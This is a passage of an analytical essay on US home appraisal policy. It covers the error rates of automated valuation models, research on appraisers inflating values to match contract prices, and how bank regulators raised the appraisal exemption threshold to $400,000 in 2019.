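AVMs are most accurate where there are many similar houses and frequent sales. Idealogic, a developer, roughly estimates that a good model's typical errors are in the low to middle single digits in percentage terms for uniform suburban houses, and that errors routinely exceed 10% in thin rural markets, for custom-built luxury homes, and for run-down homes with unapproved building work. Academic research finds a similar pattern.

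Jiang and Zhang studied US home sales from 2000 to 2020. Prices were hardest to predict for older houses and for those much smaller or larger than others nearby. Errors were also larger in areas with fewer people or more vacant homes, and in low-income and majority-Black zip codes. Recently renovated houses were easier to value. Most areas where homes were hard to value in 2010 were still hard to value in 2020, which suggests that the cause is the housing itself more than temporary market conditions.

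An unusual house is hard to value for two reasons. Few similar houses have sold, and few buyers are interested, so the price depends more on who happens to be looking that month. More computing power might help with the first problem but not much with the second.

A human appraiser also faces both problems. Jiang and Zhang estimate that the price of an individual house typically differs from their model's prediction by about 26%. Appraisers usually use three to seven comparable sales. Even if those houses were identical to the one being valued, the average of seven prices would have a standard deviation of about 10%, and the average of three about 15%. In the data, appraisals were further from sale prices in the areas where the model did badly.

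It is unclear whether replacing the model with a person makes a loan safer. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little studied about 9 million refinancing appraisals from 2013 to 2017 and found that loan-to-value ratios based on appraisals ranked loans by default risk about as well as those based on an automated valuation model (AVM), because the appraisers' bias weakened the ranking about as much as the model's noise did. For purchase loans, *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2017) found that AVM estimates predicted default better than appraisals did.

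### What an error of 10% means for a loan

A lender can use the FSD to estimate how likely a home is to be worth less than the loan. Suppose the true value is the model's estimate multiplied by (1 + e), where the error e follows a normal curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation equal to the FSD. The home is worth less than the loan when 1 + e is smaller than the LTV. The chance of that is:

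Φ((LTV − 1) / FSD)

Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. For an 80% LTV and an FSD of 10%, the result is Φ(−2), or about 2%.

| FSD | 80% LTV | 90% LTV | 97% LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 2% | 16% | 38% |
| 13%, the top of Freddie Mac's "high" confidence band | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 20%, the top of its "medium" band | 16% | 31% | 44% |

At a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of 80%, a better model greatly reduces the risk that an overvaluation will exceed the borrower's stake. It helps much less at 97%, because the stake is so small that almost any overvaluation exceeds it. With a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10%, raising the LTV limit from 80% to 90% has the same effect on this risk as keeping the limit at 80% and using a model with twice the error.

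The numbers in the table are probably too low, partly because large errors are more common than a normal curve implies. If 70% of estimates are within 10% of the sale price, a normal curve would put about 96% within 20%. ATTOM reported only 85% for its older model, so about four times as many estimates missed by more than 20% as the curve predicts. Some of the excess comes from combining houses that are easy to value with houses that are hard to value in one total. A separate FSD for each house would account for this if the FSDs were accurate, but an FSD based on past sales may be too small when the market changes.

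The formula also assumes that the model is right on average. If true values average 5% below the estimates, the chance that the loan exceeds the home's true value rises from 2% to 7% at 80% LTV and from 16% to 31% at 90%. This can happen even with an unbiased model if borrowers and lenders tend to use its estimates only when they are high.

If selling costs take 10% of the sale price, as in the earlier example, the lender on an 80% loan needs a sale at about 89% of the original valuation to recover the loan. With an FSD of 10%, the chance that the true value is below that level is 13%. For a 90% loan, the lender needs a sale at the full valuation, and the chance of a lower true value is 50%. These are the chances of a shortfall if the lender has to foreclose, and most borrowers never default.

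### When an inspection pays for itself

The chance of default is what makes it reasonable to skip some inspections. Let c be the cost of an inspection and valuation by a person, p the chance that the borrower defaults, and d the loss that the inspection would avoid in each default, as a share of the home's value V. The average saving from an inspection is p × d × V. It is worth paying for when that is greater than c, or:

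V > c / (p × d)

With Fannie Mae's figure of $550 for the cost of an appraisal, a 2% chance of default and an avoided loss of 5%, the cutoff is $550 / (0.02 × 0.05), or $550,000. If the chance of default is 4%, the cutoff falls to $275,000. Inspecting the $400,000 house would save the lender $400 on average with the safer borrower and $800 with the riskier one, so the lender should pay the $550 only for the riskier borrower.

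This gives some support to a dollar threshold, since the same percentage error costs more on an expensive house. But it doesn't support raising the threshold just because house prices have risen. If all prices double while c, p and d stay the same, the cutoff stays at $550,000 and more houses should get an inspection. The cutoff should rise if inspections become more expensive or borrowers become safer. Higher prices could justify a higher threshold if appraisal fees rose with them, but regulators would then have to look at fees.

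The 5% for avoided losses is the weakest of these inputs, because it depends heavily on the LTV. Suppose the FSD and selling costs are both 10%, house prices are flat and the inspection reveals the exact value. The average loss avoided per default is then about 0.6% of the estimated value on an 80% loan and 3.6% on a 90% loan. With a 2% chance of default, the cutoffs are about $4.6 million and $770,000. If prices fall by 10% before the default, the cutoff for the 80% loan drops to about $1 million. Real inspections are less accurate, which raises the cutoffs, but borrowers who owe more than their home is worth are more likely to default, which lowers them.

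These calculations support a limit based on the home's value, the LTV and the borrower's credit risk, which is closer to the Enterprises' approach than to the bank regulators' single dollar figure. By the same reasoning, at a 2% chance of default, Freddie Mac's $200 fee in 2000 would have covered an average extra loss of $10,000 on each defaulted loan.

### Errors that many loans share

The break-even rule applies to one loan at a time and averages over good and bad outcomes. That is reasonable only if errors on different loans are independent.

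Suppose a lender has 1,000 loans of $320,000, each on a house that a model has valued at $400,000. The estimates add up to $400 million. If the FSD is 10% and the errors are independent, the typical error on one house is $40,000, but overestimates and underestimates largely offset each other, so the standard deviation of the total is about $1.3 million, or 0.3%. If the model instead overvalues every house by 10% of its estimate, the houses are worth $40 million less than the lender thinks.

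Even when errors are independent, the lender loses money on overvalued homes and gains nothing extra on undervalued ones. Suppose 2% of the borrowers default, selling costs are 10% and house prices are flat. Of the 20 homes the lender sells, about three will bring in less than the loan, for a total loss of roughly $48,000. The lender can plan for a loss of that size and cover it with a slightly higher interest rate.

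With a shared overvaluation of 10% on top of the individual errors, about nine of the 20 sales will leave a shortfall, and the total loss will be about $249,000. If a recession also doubles the number of defaults, the loss will be about $498,000, more than ten times the original figure.

A limit on the size of each loan does nothing about this. If the lender halved its maximum loan and made 2,000 loans instead of 1,000, it would have the same amount at risk and the same 10% overvaluation. A lower LTV limit would help, because it leaves more room for error on every loan. A limit on the total amount lent using any one model would also help.

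A mistake in a common data source, an index that lags behind a falling market, or a model that many lenders use can cause a shared error. House prices also move together. Jiang and Zhang cite an estimate that only about half of the volatility in an individual house's price is specific to that house. Even an AVM that matched every sale price in 2006 would have left lenders exposed to the fall in prices that followed.

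Lenders can find some shared errors cheaply by appraising a random sample of houses. Appraising 100 of the 1,000 houses would cost about $55,000 instead of $550,000. Even if the appraisals were as noisy as the model, the average difference between the two would usually be accurate to within three percentage points, which is enough to reveal a 10% overvaluation. But this works only if the appraisers are right on average. If they tend to approve whatever price the lender needs, the sample will make an inflated model look accurate.

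## Inflated appraisals and the rules that followed, 2003 to 2015

US appraisers seldom value a home below the price its buyer has agreed to pay. In the data researchers have studied, roughly one in ten appraisals or fewer fall below the contract price. About half would if buyers paid the market price on average and appraisers erred equally in both directions. This matters because people usually treat an appraiser's visit as the safe standard against which to judge a model or a waiver.

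### Why appraisers tend to confirm the price

The lender orders the appraisal and routinely tells the appraiser the contract price and the loan amount. Because the appraiser knows what value the lender needs and depends on lenders for more work, the lender can influence the appraisal without asking for a particular number.

The lender must calculate the LTV from the contract price or the appraisal, whichever is lower, so an appraisal below the price raises the LTV, while one above it has no effect. If a buyer borrows $320,000 to buy a $400,000 house and the appraiser values it at $390,000, her LTV rises from 80% to 82%. She will normally have to pay for mortgage insurance or put down another $8,000. If the sale collapses, the lender loses its fee, the agents lose their commissions and the seller has to start again.

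Calem and colleagues turned these incentives into a model in which the appraiser weighs the risk of losing the sale against the risk of overvaluing the house. The appraiser picks the reported value r that minimises:

b(v − r) + d(r − a)²

Here v and a are the logarithms of the contract price and the appraiser's honest estimate, and a is below v. The constants b and d are the penalties for endangering the sale and for exaggerating. Squaring the exaggeration means small exaggerations carry almost no penalty, which is realistic because an extra 1% on the value hardly changes the lender's expected loss.

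The appraiser does best to exaggerate by b/2d, or by less if that is enough to reach the contract price. If b/2d is 5% and the contract price is $400,000, an honest estimate of $390,000 is reported as $400,000, and an honest estimate of $340,000 is reported as about $357,000. Reported values therefore cluster at exactly the contract price, and even the appraisals below it are too high. The lender can no longer distinguish a house worth $390,000 from one worth $400,000.

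In the model, the appraiser weighs costs as the lender would. A lender that expects someone else to bear the loss has less reason to mind an overvaluation. That would make d smaller and so increase the exaggeration.

### Exact matches in 1.3 million applications

Calem and colleagues tested the model on 1.3 million applications from 2013 to 2015 for fixed-rate loans to buy main homes, all from one of the Enterprises. The data include applications that never became loans, so they cover sales that low appraisals stopped, which a sample of completed loans would leave out.

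| Valuation compared with the contract price | Appraisals | AVM estimates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% below | 1.9% | 40.6% |
| Up to 5% below | 4.5% | 25.8% |
| Exactly equal | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Up to 5% above | 56.4% | 19.1% |
| More than 5% above | 7.7% | 14.6% |

Some of the exact matches have an innocent explanation. A contract price is good evidence of a house's value, so an appraiser whose own estimate is very close to it might reasonably defer to it. But appraisers who did this impartially would round down to the price as often as they rounded up to it. In the data, 25.6% of appraisals were above the price by 1% or less, and only 0.7% were below it by 1% or less.

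The pattern was strongest where a low appraisal would raise the cost of mortgage insurance. That cost rises in steps as LTV increases, and 56% of applicants asked for an LTV of exactly 80%, 90% or 95%, just below a step. At 80%, 5.2% of appraisals were below the contract price, compared with 10.1% at 79% and 9.3% at 81%. The share of AVM estimates below the contract price did not dip at 80%.

Above 80% LTV, appraisals were low for 4.8% of buyers at one of these boundaries and 9.1% of other buyers. Buyers who stretch to reach a boundary may also bid less, which would make low appraisals rarer without any inflation. The researchers found some evidence of this, but the difference in bidding was too small to explain the gap. Exact matches were also more common at the boundaries when the researchers compared appraisals by the same appraiser.

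They then looked at 900,000 loans from 2003 to 2009 whose outcomes they knew. About 45% had an appraisal exactly equal to the sale price. Overall, 4.5% of borrowers fell at least 120 days behind within three years. The rate was about three-quarters of a percentage point higher for exact matches than for otherwise similar loans. When an appraisal was above the price, a higher value was associated with fewer defaults. When it was at or below the price, the appraised value was unrelated to default, but the AVM estimate still predicted it. This is the main reason the AVM predicted default better overall.

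The comparison is somewhat unfair to appraisers because it covers only completed loans. It leaves out buyers who walked away after a low appraisal, some of whom would have defaulted.

### How an appraiser reaches the number

An appraiser has to justify a home's value with comparable sales, adjusting each one for its differences from the home, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), as described by Calem and colleagues, compared pairs of appraisals of the same foreclosed homes. The first appraisal took place soon after the lender took possession, and the second came after a buyer with a mortgage had agreed a price. The comparison showed how appraisers used adjustments to support the contract price when a lower value was warranted. According to Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, later work by the same group found that appraisers did this mainly in the final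 step, by giving more weight to the comparable sales that supported the price.

Some appraisers appear to have gone further and misreported facts. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examined cases from 2013 to 2017 in which one appraiser had described the same property more than once. Some appeared to understate the features of a comparable house when the new contract price was above the AVM's estimate. If an appraiser records a comparable house of 2,000 square feet as 1,900, then at $100 a square foot, the house under appraisal looks $10,000 more valuable. A reviewer who sees only one report would have trouble noticing this, but a computer that compares all of an appraiser's reports can easily find the contradiction.

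### Refinancing, where the appraiser should not know the target

A refinancing has no contract price, but the loan application contains an estimate of the home's value from the owner and the loan officer. Nobody is allowed to tell the appraiser that figure. Refinancings therefore gave Krivorotov and Lacour-Little a cleaner test of appraiser independence than purchases did, because an appraiser who doesn't know the estimate should match it only by chance.

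Among about 2 million refinancings in which the owner took out little or no cash, 7.5% of appraisals matched the owner's estimate exactly. A simulation showed that chance and rounding could not account for this. Matches were more common when the requested LTV was high and when the owner's estimate was above the AVM's. They were also concentrated among certain appraisers. Of those with at least ten appraisals in the data, about 15% never matched the owner's estimate.

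This study found no evidence for the usual suspicion that compliant appraisers get more work. Loans whose appraisals exactly matched the estimate were also no more likely to be approved. The researchers warned that appraisers might match estimates mainly when business is slow, which would hide any reward. Loans from appraisers who often matched the estimate defaulted slightly more, though not in every version of the analysis.

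Hiding the target probably explains some of the difference between 30% and 7.5% exact matches. But an owner's estimate is also much weaker evidence of value than a price that a buyer and seller have negotiated, so an honest appraiser would match it less often even if the target weren't hidden.

### Inflated values in loans sold to investors

Before the 2008 crisis, lenders sold many mortgages to be bundled into private securities, which had no guarantee from an Enterprise. The investors who bought these securities could not inspect the houses and saw little of the appraisals.

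Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that 45% of purchase appraisals for securitized mortgages exactly equalled the purchase price. On average, appraisals were 5% above AVM values. High appraisals predicted missed payments and losses on the securities. Borrowers with high appraisals also paid higher interest rates, which suggests that lenders had some idea of the risk, but the prices of the securities hardly reflected it.

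Diop, Yavas and Zhu (2021), in *Appraisal Inflation and Private Mortgage Securitization*, asked whether lenders kept the loans with less inflated appraisals and sold the rest. They studied refinancing loans too large for the Enterprises to buy, and compared each appraisal with the house's next sale price, adjusted for changes in local prices. If an appraiser valued a house at $900,000 and it sold for $880,000 after local prices had risen 10%, the house was worth about $800,000 at the time of the loan and the appraisal was 12.5% too high.

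At the main LTV boundaries, appraisal inflation was 3.1 percentage points higher on loans that lenders sold than on similar loans they kept. Away from the boundaries, inflation had no significant effect on which loans lenders sold. The difference at the boundaries came largely from cash-out refinancings. It was greater for small lenders, who probably knew the local market better, and for lenders with no ties to the company issuing the securities. The sold loans at the boundaries also defaulted more. Unlike the other study, this one found no sign that the interest rates on these loans reflected the added risk. Neither study found that investors earned more for bearing it.

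These results are hard to explain as honest mistakes, because honest mistakes would not depend on who would own the loan. They fit better with lenders checking values less carefully, or using what they knew, when someone else would bear the loss.

Some borrowers and lenders misstated more than the house's value. In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) looked for hidden second mortgages, false claims that the owner would live in the house, and overstated appraisals. They found at least one of these in about 48% of loans, and loans with misreporting were 51% more likely to have missed payments. Misreporting was about as common in loans with full documentation as in those with little, so requiring more paperwork had evidently not prevented it.

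### The limits of using a model to catch inflation

Several of these studies compare appraisals with values from an AVM, which has errors of its own. Diop and colleagues cite an estimate, also by Griffin and Maturana, that 45% of appraisals during the lending boom were at least 5% above the AVM's value. AVM error alone could account for much of that share. If every appraisal had been exactly right and the AVM had been unbiased, with an FSD of 10%, about 31% of appraisals would still have been at least 5% above the AVM's value. With an FSD of 20%, the share would have been 40%.

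A model's estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. In the 2013 to 2015 data, contract prices were 3.9% above the AVM's estimates on average, because the model relied on completed sales while prices were rising. After Calem and colleagues corrected for recent price growth, the average gap almost disappeared. This bias partly explains the large share of AVM estimates more than 5% below the contract price. An appraiser may also value a house above the AVM's estimate because of something missing from the model's data, such as a new kitchen.

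The better evidence of inflation doesn't depend on a model. Random error in an AVM cannot cause appraisals to equal the price to the dollar or become less negative at exactly 80% LTV, and it cannot explain why one appraiser would describe the same house in two ways. This evidence shows a pattern across many loans but seldom proves that a particular appraisal is dishonest.

Even a noisy model can warn a lender that a buyer is overpaying. *House Price Markups and Mortgage Defaults* (Carrillo, Doerner and Larson, 2018), a study by economists at FHFA and George Washington University, compared sale prices on 3.4 million purchase loans with estimates of the average market price for the same kind of home. The gap predicted defaults and the size of the resulting losses, even after controlling for LTV. In an early version that Calem and colleagues quote, the default rate was nearly twice as high for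 homes that sold for 20% more than the estimate as for homes that sold for 20% less. *What Happens After You Overpay for a House* (Wu and Rosenblatt, 2018) reached a similar result at Fannie Mae using several valuation models.

Inside Mortgage Finance's *Generous Appraisals Hurt Loan Performance* (2018) described the FHFA study as being about inflated appraisals, but the study's revised version measures what buyers paid. The study is still relevant to appraisals because an appraiser who confirms the contract price gives no warning that the buyer is overpaying.

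Inflated appraisals can also bias the models that might replace appraisers. A value above the contract price doesn't affect a purchase loan, since the lender uses the lower figure, but it may stay in a database for years. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Working Paper Touts Benefit Of Automated Valuation Models* (2018) reports that more than 25% of rural appraisals on loans the Enterprises acquired between 2012 and 2016 were over 5% above the contract price. The research behind that figure, by Alexander Bogin and Jessica Shui of FHFA, suggested that models could be less biased and more accurate than appraisals in rural areas. But rural areas have few sales on which to train a model. If Fannie Mae checks a waiver against old appraisals, both figures may be too high.

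### What an appraiser still adds

Low appraisals are rare but useful to buyers. According to Calem and colleagues, Fout and Yao (2016) found that after a low appraisal, the chance that the buyer and seller would agree on a lower price rose from 8% to 51%. The chance that the sale would fall through was 32%, compared with 25% for all sales. A low appraisal therefore leads to a lower price much more often than it stops a sale that would have gone ahead. These findings partly answer the argument that a valuation comes too late to help a buyer who has already signed, since purchase contracts typically let the buyer renegotiate or withdraw after a low appraisal.

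An interior visit also records the home's condition. The standard appraisal form covers floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and basement, and has standard codes for quality and condition. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little call these codes highly informative for valuing a home. An AVM that assumes average condition lacks this information, which matters most for homes whose condition is far from average. The AVM could, however, use a visitor's record of the home without using the appraiser's opinion of its value.

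It is reasonable to trust an appraiser's description of a house more than the final value, because a later visitor can check the number of bathrooms more directly than anyone can check an opinion of value. The description is still not always honest, as the misreported comparables show.

### Rules to protect appraisers from pressure

Krivorotov and Lacour-Little recount a case from November 2007 in which the lender Washington Mutual allegedly threatened to drop its appraisal supplier, eAppraiseIT, unless it used a list of approved appraisers. Appraisers claimed that a place on the list depended on giving high values, even when lower ones were accurate.

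After an investigation by New York's attorney general, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac agreed to adopt the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009. The code was meant to separate the people who choose appraisers from the people who profit when a loan closes. Many lenders did this by hiring appraisal management companies, which select appraisers and check their work. The code expired in 2010, but Congress drew on it for the Dodd-Frank Act, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted similar rules. Fannie Mae's version forbids lenders from asking for a desired value before the report is complete or from threatening an appraiser with loss of work.

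The code seems to have helped a little. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little cite research by Ding and Nakamura (2016) showing that appraisals under the code became at least 2.1 percentage points more likely to be low than those outside it. That is a noticeable change when fewer than 10% of appraisals are low. The evidence on management companies is less consistent. Calem and colleagues found fewer exact matches when a management company was involved, but Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Research Paper Examines AMC vs. Non-AMC Appraisals* describes FHFA research that found few differences in quality.

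The share of applications with an appraisal equal to the contract price barely changed from 2007 to 2015, staying between 25% and 30% every year. *Disclosure Dilemmas* (Doerner, Seiler and Suandi, 2025) reported that appraisals matched or exceeded the contract price 89.2% of the time.

The likely reason is that the rules banned open pressure but left the incentives in place. Appraisers still see the contract price, and lenders still have to calculate LTV from the lower of that price and the appraisal. Calem and colleagues suggested calculating LTV from the contract price and treating the appraisal as separate information about risk. They also suggested letting appraisers report a range. Either change would make an honest low appraisal less likely to stop a sale. The first would also remove an automatic safeguard against overpriced homes, because lenders could choose whether to act on a low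 appraisal.

Even if appraisals and contract prices were both right on average, the lower of the two would be too low on average, by 1.6% to 4% according to Calem and colleagues. Some inflation by appraisers may simply offset this shortfall, though not necessarily on the same houses.

### Extending the rules to evaluations and models

In December 2010, bank regulators replaced their 1994 guidance with the *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, which applied similar ideas to evaluations and AVMs. The clearest example is the ban on "value shopping", because choosing the model that gives the highest value has much the same effect as dropping appraisers who come in low. Even when a model sets the value, the person choosing between models may have an interest in the sale.

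The guidelines are not binding, however, and cover only the institutions those agencies supervise. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to set binding quality-control standards for AVMs used in mortgage lending. The controls were to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest and include random testing. Regulators did not finish the rule until 2024, more than a decade after binding rules on appraisers' independence took effect.

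### An exemption that rises with consumer prices

The Dodd-Frank Act required more human work for some of the riskiest loans through the interior-visit rule for higher-priced mortgages. According to National Mortgage News' *Feds raise appraisal exemption for higher-priced mortgages*, an ordinary first mortgage is higher-priced when its annual percentage rate is at least 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark for borrowers with good credit. The margin is 2.5 points for very large loans and 3.5 points for second mortgages. If the benchmark is 6.5%, an ordinary first mortgage at 8% is higher-priced.

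Loans with high rates usually have a higher risk of default, so an inspection is more likely to be worth its cost. But the evidence on purchase appraisals suggests that inspections are better at finding physical defects, such as a leaking roof, than at detecting an inflated price. The requirement also has several exemptions, including one for "qualified mortgages", which meet federal standards intended to ensure that borrowers can repay.

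When the rules took effect in January 2014, they exempted loans of $25,000 or less. According to the Federal Register, regulators raise this limit each year in line with any increase in the consumer price index for urban wage earners and clerical workers. That index rose by 3.9% in the year to June 2026, so the limit will rise from $34,200 to $35,500 on January 1, 2027, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Regulators Raise 2027 Appraisal Exemption Threshold for Higher-Priced Mortgages to $35,500* (2026). The new limit will be 42% higher than the 2014 limit.

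The dollar threshold for ordinary bank loans has no such formula. Regulators left it at $250,000 for 25 years and then raised it by 60% in one step, to $400,000. If they applied the 3.9% adjustment to the current figure, the threshold would rise by $15,600 in 2027.

Indexing stops inflation from shrinking an exemption, and it gives lenders and appraisers nothing to lobby over each year. It also prevents regulators from presenting a real loosening as an adjustment for inflation. If appraisal fees follow consumer prices, then under the break-even rule for inspections, consumer prices are also a better index than house prices.

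When a limit rises automatically with consumer prices, nobody has to look at losses first, and the increase is the same whether defaults have halved or doubled. Raising the dollar threshold at least requires a written finding that the new level is safe.

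## How US bank regulators chose $400,000, 2017 to 2019

In March 2017, US bank regulators told Congress that they would keep the appraisal threshold for home loans at $250,000. In December 2018 they proposed raising it to $400,000, and the increase took effect in October 2019. They reached this different conclusion from much the same facts, and nothing they published in between showed how loans without appraisals had performed.

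### The refusal in 2017 and the commercial increase

Congress requires the federal banking agencies to review their rules at least once every ten years and look for any that are outdated or too burdensome. The *Joint Report to Congress* (2017), published by the agencies' coordinating council, the FFIEC, describes the second of these reviews. About 25 commenters wanted higher appraisal thresholds and about 125 opposed them. Several supporters asked for $500,000, and one opponent wanted to cut the limit to $25,000. Others suggested an exemption based on loan-to-value ratio, local median price or bank size.

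The regulators kept the home threshold at $250,000 because they had concerns about safety and about consumers, and because they thought raising it would save banks little. Other government agencies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already required appraisals for most home loans. The regulators estimated that at least 90% of new home loans in 2014 fell outside their own appraisal rule. They repeated these reasons in the Federal Register in 2018. The National Association of Realtors, which represents real estate agents, had written in support of keeping the $250,000 threshold.

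The agencies did agree to raise the limit for commercial property. Using a price index, they estimated that a property that cost $250,000 in June 1994 would have cost about $760,000 in December 2016. But commercial prices swing widely, so in July 2017 the agencies proposed $400,000, a little less than the property would have cost at the market's low in March 2010. Many supporters asked for more, and in April 2018 the agencies adopted $500,000. They explained in the Federal Register that if the trend to the 2010 low had continued, the property would have cost about $509,000 by the end of 2017. They rejected $750,000 because it was close to the index's high point and because loans of that size might be too large for small banks' capital.

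In May 2018 Congress exempted rural home loans below $400,000 from the appraisal requirement if the bank kept the loan and had contacted at least three appraisers without finding one available at a normal fee within a reasonable time. The agencies' later threshold made these conditions almost irrelevant, since it let a rural bank skip the appraisal without looking for an appraiser. Critics said this went against what Congress had intended. The agencies replied that Congress had not changed their power to set thresholds. They also required an evaluation for loans under the rural exemption, which Congress had not done.

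### What the agencies said had changed

The agencies said they changed their minds on home loans because of continued comments from banks and state bank regulators, and further analysis of safety and consumer protection. Eberley (2019), then the FDIC's director of risk management supervision, gave the agency's board the same explanation in *Final Rule to Increase the Appraisal Threshold for Residential Real Estate Transactions*, two weeks before the board voted.

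The comments are a weak reason, because in April 2018 the agencies wrote that many commenters wanted a higher home threshold but few had introduced new factors. Perhaps the most important argument came from some commenters who expected Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to waive more appraisals, which would put banks that keep their loans at a competitive disadvantage. An opponent said the waivers were a reason for caution, because both sets of limits would be loosening at once. The agencies did not list competition from waivers among their reasons in 2019.

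Much of the further analysis compared the number of newly exempt loans with a different total. Using 2017 data, the agencies estimated that a $400,000 threshold would exempt another 214,000 loans a year. That was only 3% of all new home loans, which seems similar to the small benefit that had deterred them in 2017. But it was 16% of "regulated transactions", the loans that banks and their affiliates made and did not sell to the Enterprises or insure through the government. The agencies now called the relief meaningful.

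The regulators also used the 3% figure as evidence that raising the threshold was safe. In 2017 they had argued that their rule's limited reach made the threshold not worth raising, but in 2018 they argued that the same limited reach meant raising it would do little harm. Both arguments are reasonable, though the rule's reach had hardly changed. In the 2017 data, about 9% of new home loans were regulated transactions above $250,000.

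### From $250,000 to $400,000

The agencies calculated what a home that sold for $250,000 in June 1994 would have cost later, and printed the results in the Federal Register:

| Year | Case-Shiller index | FHFA index | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, near the peak | $578,813 | $511,636 | $341,109 |
| 2011, near the low | $445,152 | $414,629 | $379,997 |
| 2019 | $643,750 | $621,448 | $429,240 |

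The regulators chose $400,000 because it was close to the 2011 low and consistent with the rise in consumer prices. They called this approach conservative. A home priced at the old limit in 1994 would have cost at least 55% more than the new limit by 2019.

One commenter asked why the agencies had adjusted the home threshold only to the low in prices, when for commercial property they had continued the trend past the low. The commercial figure of $509,000 matches a straight line that starts at $250,000 in June 1994, passes through the low of March 2010, and ends in December 2017. The same kind of line for homes, passing through the low of December 2011 and ending in March 2019, reaches about $483,000 on the FHFA index and $526,000 on the Case-Shiller index. The commercial method would therefore have supported a home threshold of about $500,000, which some commenters requested and which is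 about $100,000 more than the agencies chose.

The agencies answered that prices could fall again, and that the old threshold already exempted a high percentage of home loans. The second reason does not depend on price indices. The table supports anything from $380,000 to $644,000, depending on the index and on whether one stops in 2011 or 2019, so the agencies still had to use judgement to choose a figure.

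Two commenters also objected to the starting point of $250,000, saying that it had not come from any adjustment for prices and was arbitrary or improper. The agencies replied that they had started there because experience had shown that level to be safe. The calculation therefore depends on how good that experience was as evidence.

### The evidence that $250,000 had been safe

The agencies relied mainly on the rate at which banks wrote off home loans, minus the amounts they later recovered. This rate did not rise after the 1994 increase in the threshold, and it stayed between 0.08% and 0.30% from the 2001 recession to the end of 2007. From 2008 to 2013 it ranged from 0.63% to 2.04%. The agencies blamed this jump mainly on weak underwriting, meaning lenders had been careless about whether borrowers could repay.

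The calm years are weak evidence, because rising prices hide overvaluations. According to the agencies' table, home prices at least doubled between 1994 and 2006. At the average rate of growth, the price of a house that a bank had overvalued by 15% would have risen to the bank's valuation in two to two and a half years. The years when prices fell by about a fifth were a better test, but the agencies largely disregarded them.

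Weak underwriting was certainly a major cause of the losses. It also exposes weak valuations, because it leads to more defaults, and that is when a valuation matters most. The agencies themselves listed overstated appraisals among the causes, and official reviews of two failed lenders, IndyMac and Downey Savings and Loan, noted concerns about appraisals. Since these problems were with appraisals, the crisis is not evidence that evaluations are worse.

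The loss rates also covered home loans of every size. The agencies acknowledged that they did not regularly collect losses by loan size, a gap that had already weakened the case for the 1994 increase. Some commenters asked them to compare foreclosures on loans with appraisals and loans with evaluations, but the final rule contains no such comparison. The comparison would have been imperfect, because banks tend to order appraisals for riskier loans. But the agencies could probably have made a rough one, using detailed reports from large banks that showed which loans had appraisals.

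Those reports also show that large lenders had ordered appraisals on 74% of the loans they kept at or below the threshold, so low losses on those loans are poor evidence that evaluations are safe.

The agencies also reviewed examiners' reports from 2017 and 2018. Examiners had criticised both appraisals and evaluations, but the agencies judged that the number and nature of the criticisms supported a higher threshold. Outsiders cannot check this judgement because the agencies published no counts and the reports covered commercial property as well as homes.

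### How much lending the increase exempted

The increase covered a fairly small share of the money banks lend, which was a better argument for its safety. The table shows regulated transactions in 2017, with average loan sizes calculated from the agencies' totals.

| Loan size | Loans | Share of loans | Share of dollars | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $250,000, already exempt | 750,000 | 56% | 20% | $128,000 |
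| $250,000 to $400,000, newly exempt | 214,000 | 16% | 14% | $318,000 |
| Above $400,000, not exempt | 379,000 | 28% | 65% | $805,000 |

The new threshold would exempt about 35% of regulated transactions by dollar value. That was less than half the share that the 1994 threshold had exempted when it was new, which the agencies estimated at 77%.

Dollars are the right measure for a bank's solvency, but very large loans dominate the total. For borrowers, the number of loans matters more. The exempt share of loans rose from 56% to 72% overall, and from 82% to 91% in rural areas. Rural homes often have few comparable sales, so the exemption was broadest where any valuation is difficult. Some small rural lenders are also missing from the data because they do not have to report their loans.

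The practical effect was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Some of the 214,000 loans were already exempt because they qualified for sale to an Enterprise, but the agencies could not identify which ones. Banks could also keep ordering appraisals. If they did so for 74% of the newly exempt loans, about 56,000 a year would go without one.

Small banks would save little staff time. The FDIC estimated that a typical small bank would have 15 newly exempt loans a year and save half an hour of review on each, worth $519 a year. It expected borrowers to receive most of any saving on fees.

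### The arguments in the comments

The agencies received more than 560 comments. Banks, their trade associations and state bank regulators generally supported the increase. Their best argument was that inflation had tightened the rule without anyone deciding to, because $250,000 covered fewer homes as prices rose. The agencies agreed but refused requests to adjust the threshold automatically, partly because the law requires them to consider safety and obtain the consumer bureau's agreement for any increase.

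Appraisers generally opposed the change. The Appraisal Foundation (2019), whose standards board writes the profession's rules, warned that it would make real estate lending less safe. The most persuasive objection was that the agencies were about to make room for more use of AVMs without having issued the quality standards that Congress had ordered in 2010. The agencies pointed to their existing guidance, which is not binding, and noted that federal independence rules apply to evaluations as well as appraisals. However, as they had acknowledged in the proposal, those rules do not cover a value that comes solely from an AVM.

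Opponents also disputed the savings. The agencies had estimated them using Department of Veterans Affairs appraisal fees of $375 to $900, but one commenter cited a survey that found a median fee of $450 and a typical wait of seven days. The agencies accepted that their figures might be too high but said that evaluations would still save time and money.

Consumer groups argued that a limit based on loan size falls hardest on first-time, low-income and minority buyers, who are more likely to buy cheaper homes. The agencies answered that the rule for higher-priced mortgages would still require an appraisal with an interior visit for some of these buyers, but admitted that this rule was limited in scope.

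On the day the FDIC voted, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, objected that 72% of home mortgage transactions would now be exempt. It called the rules at stake protections for "the integrity of appraisals" (NCLC, 2019). The 72% is a share of regulated transactions, not of all mortgages.

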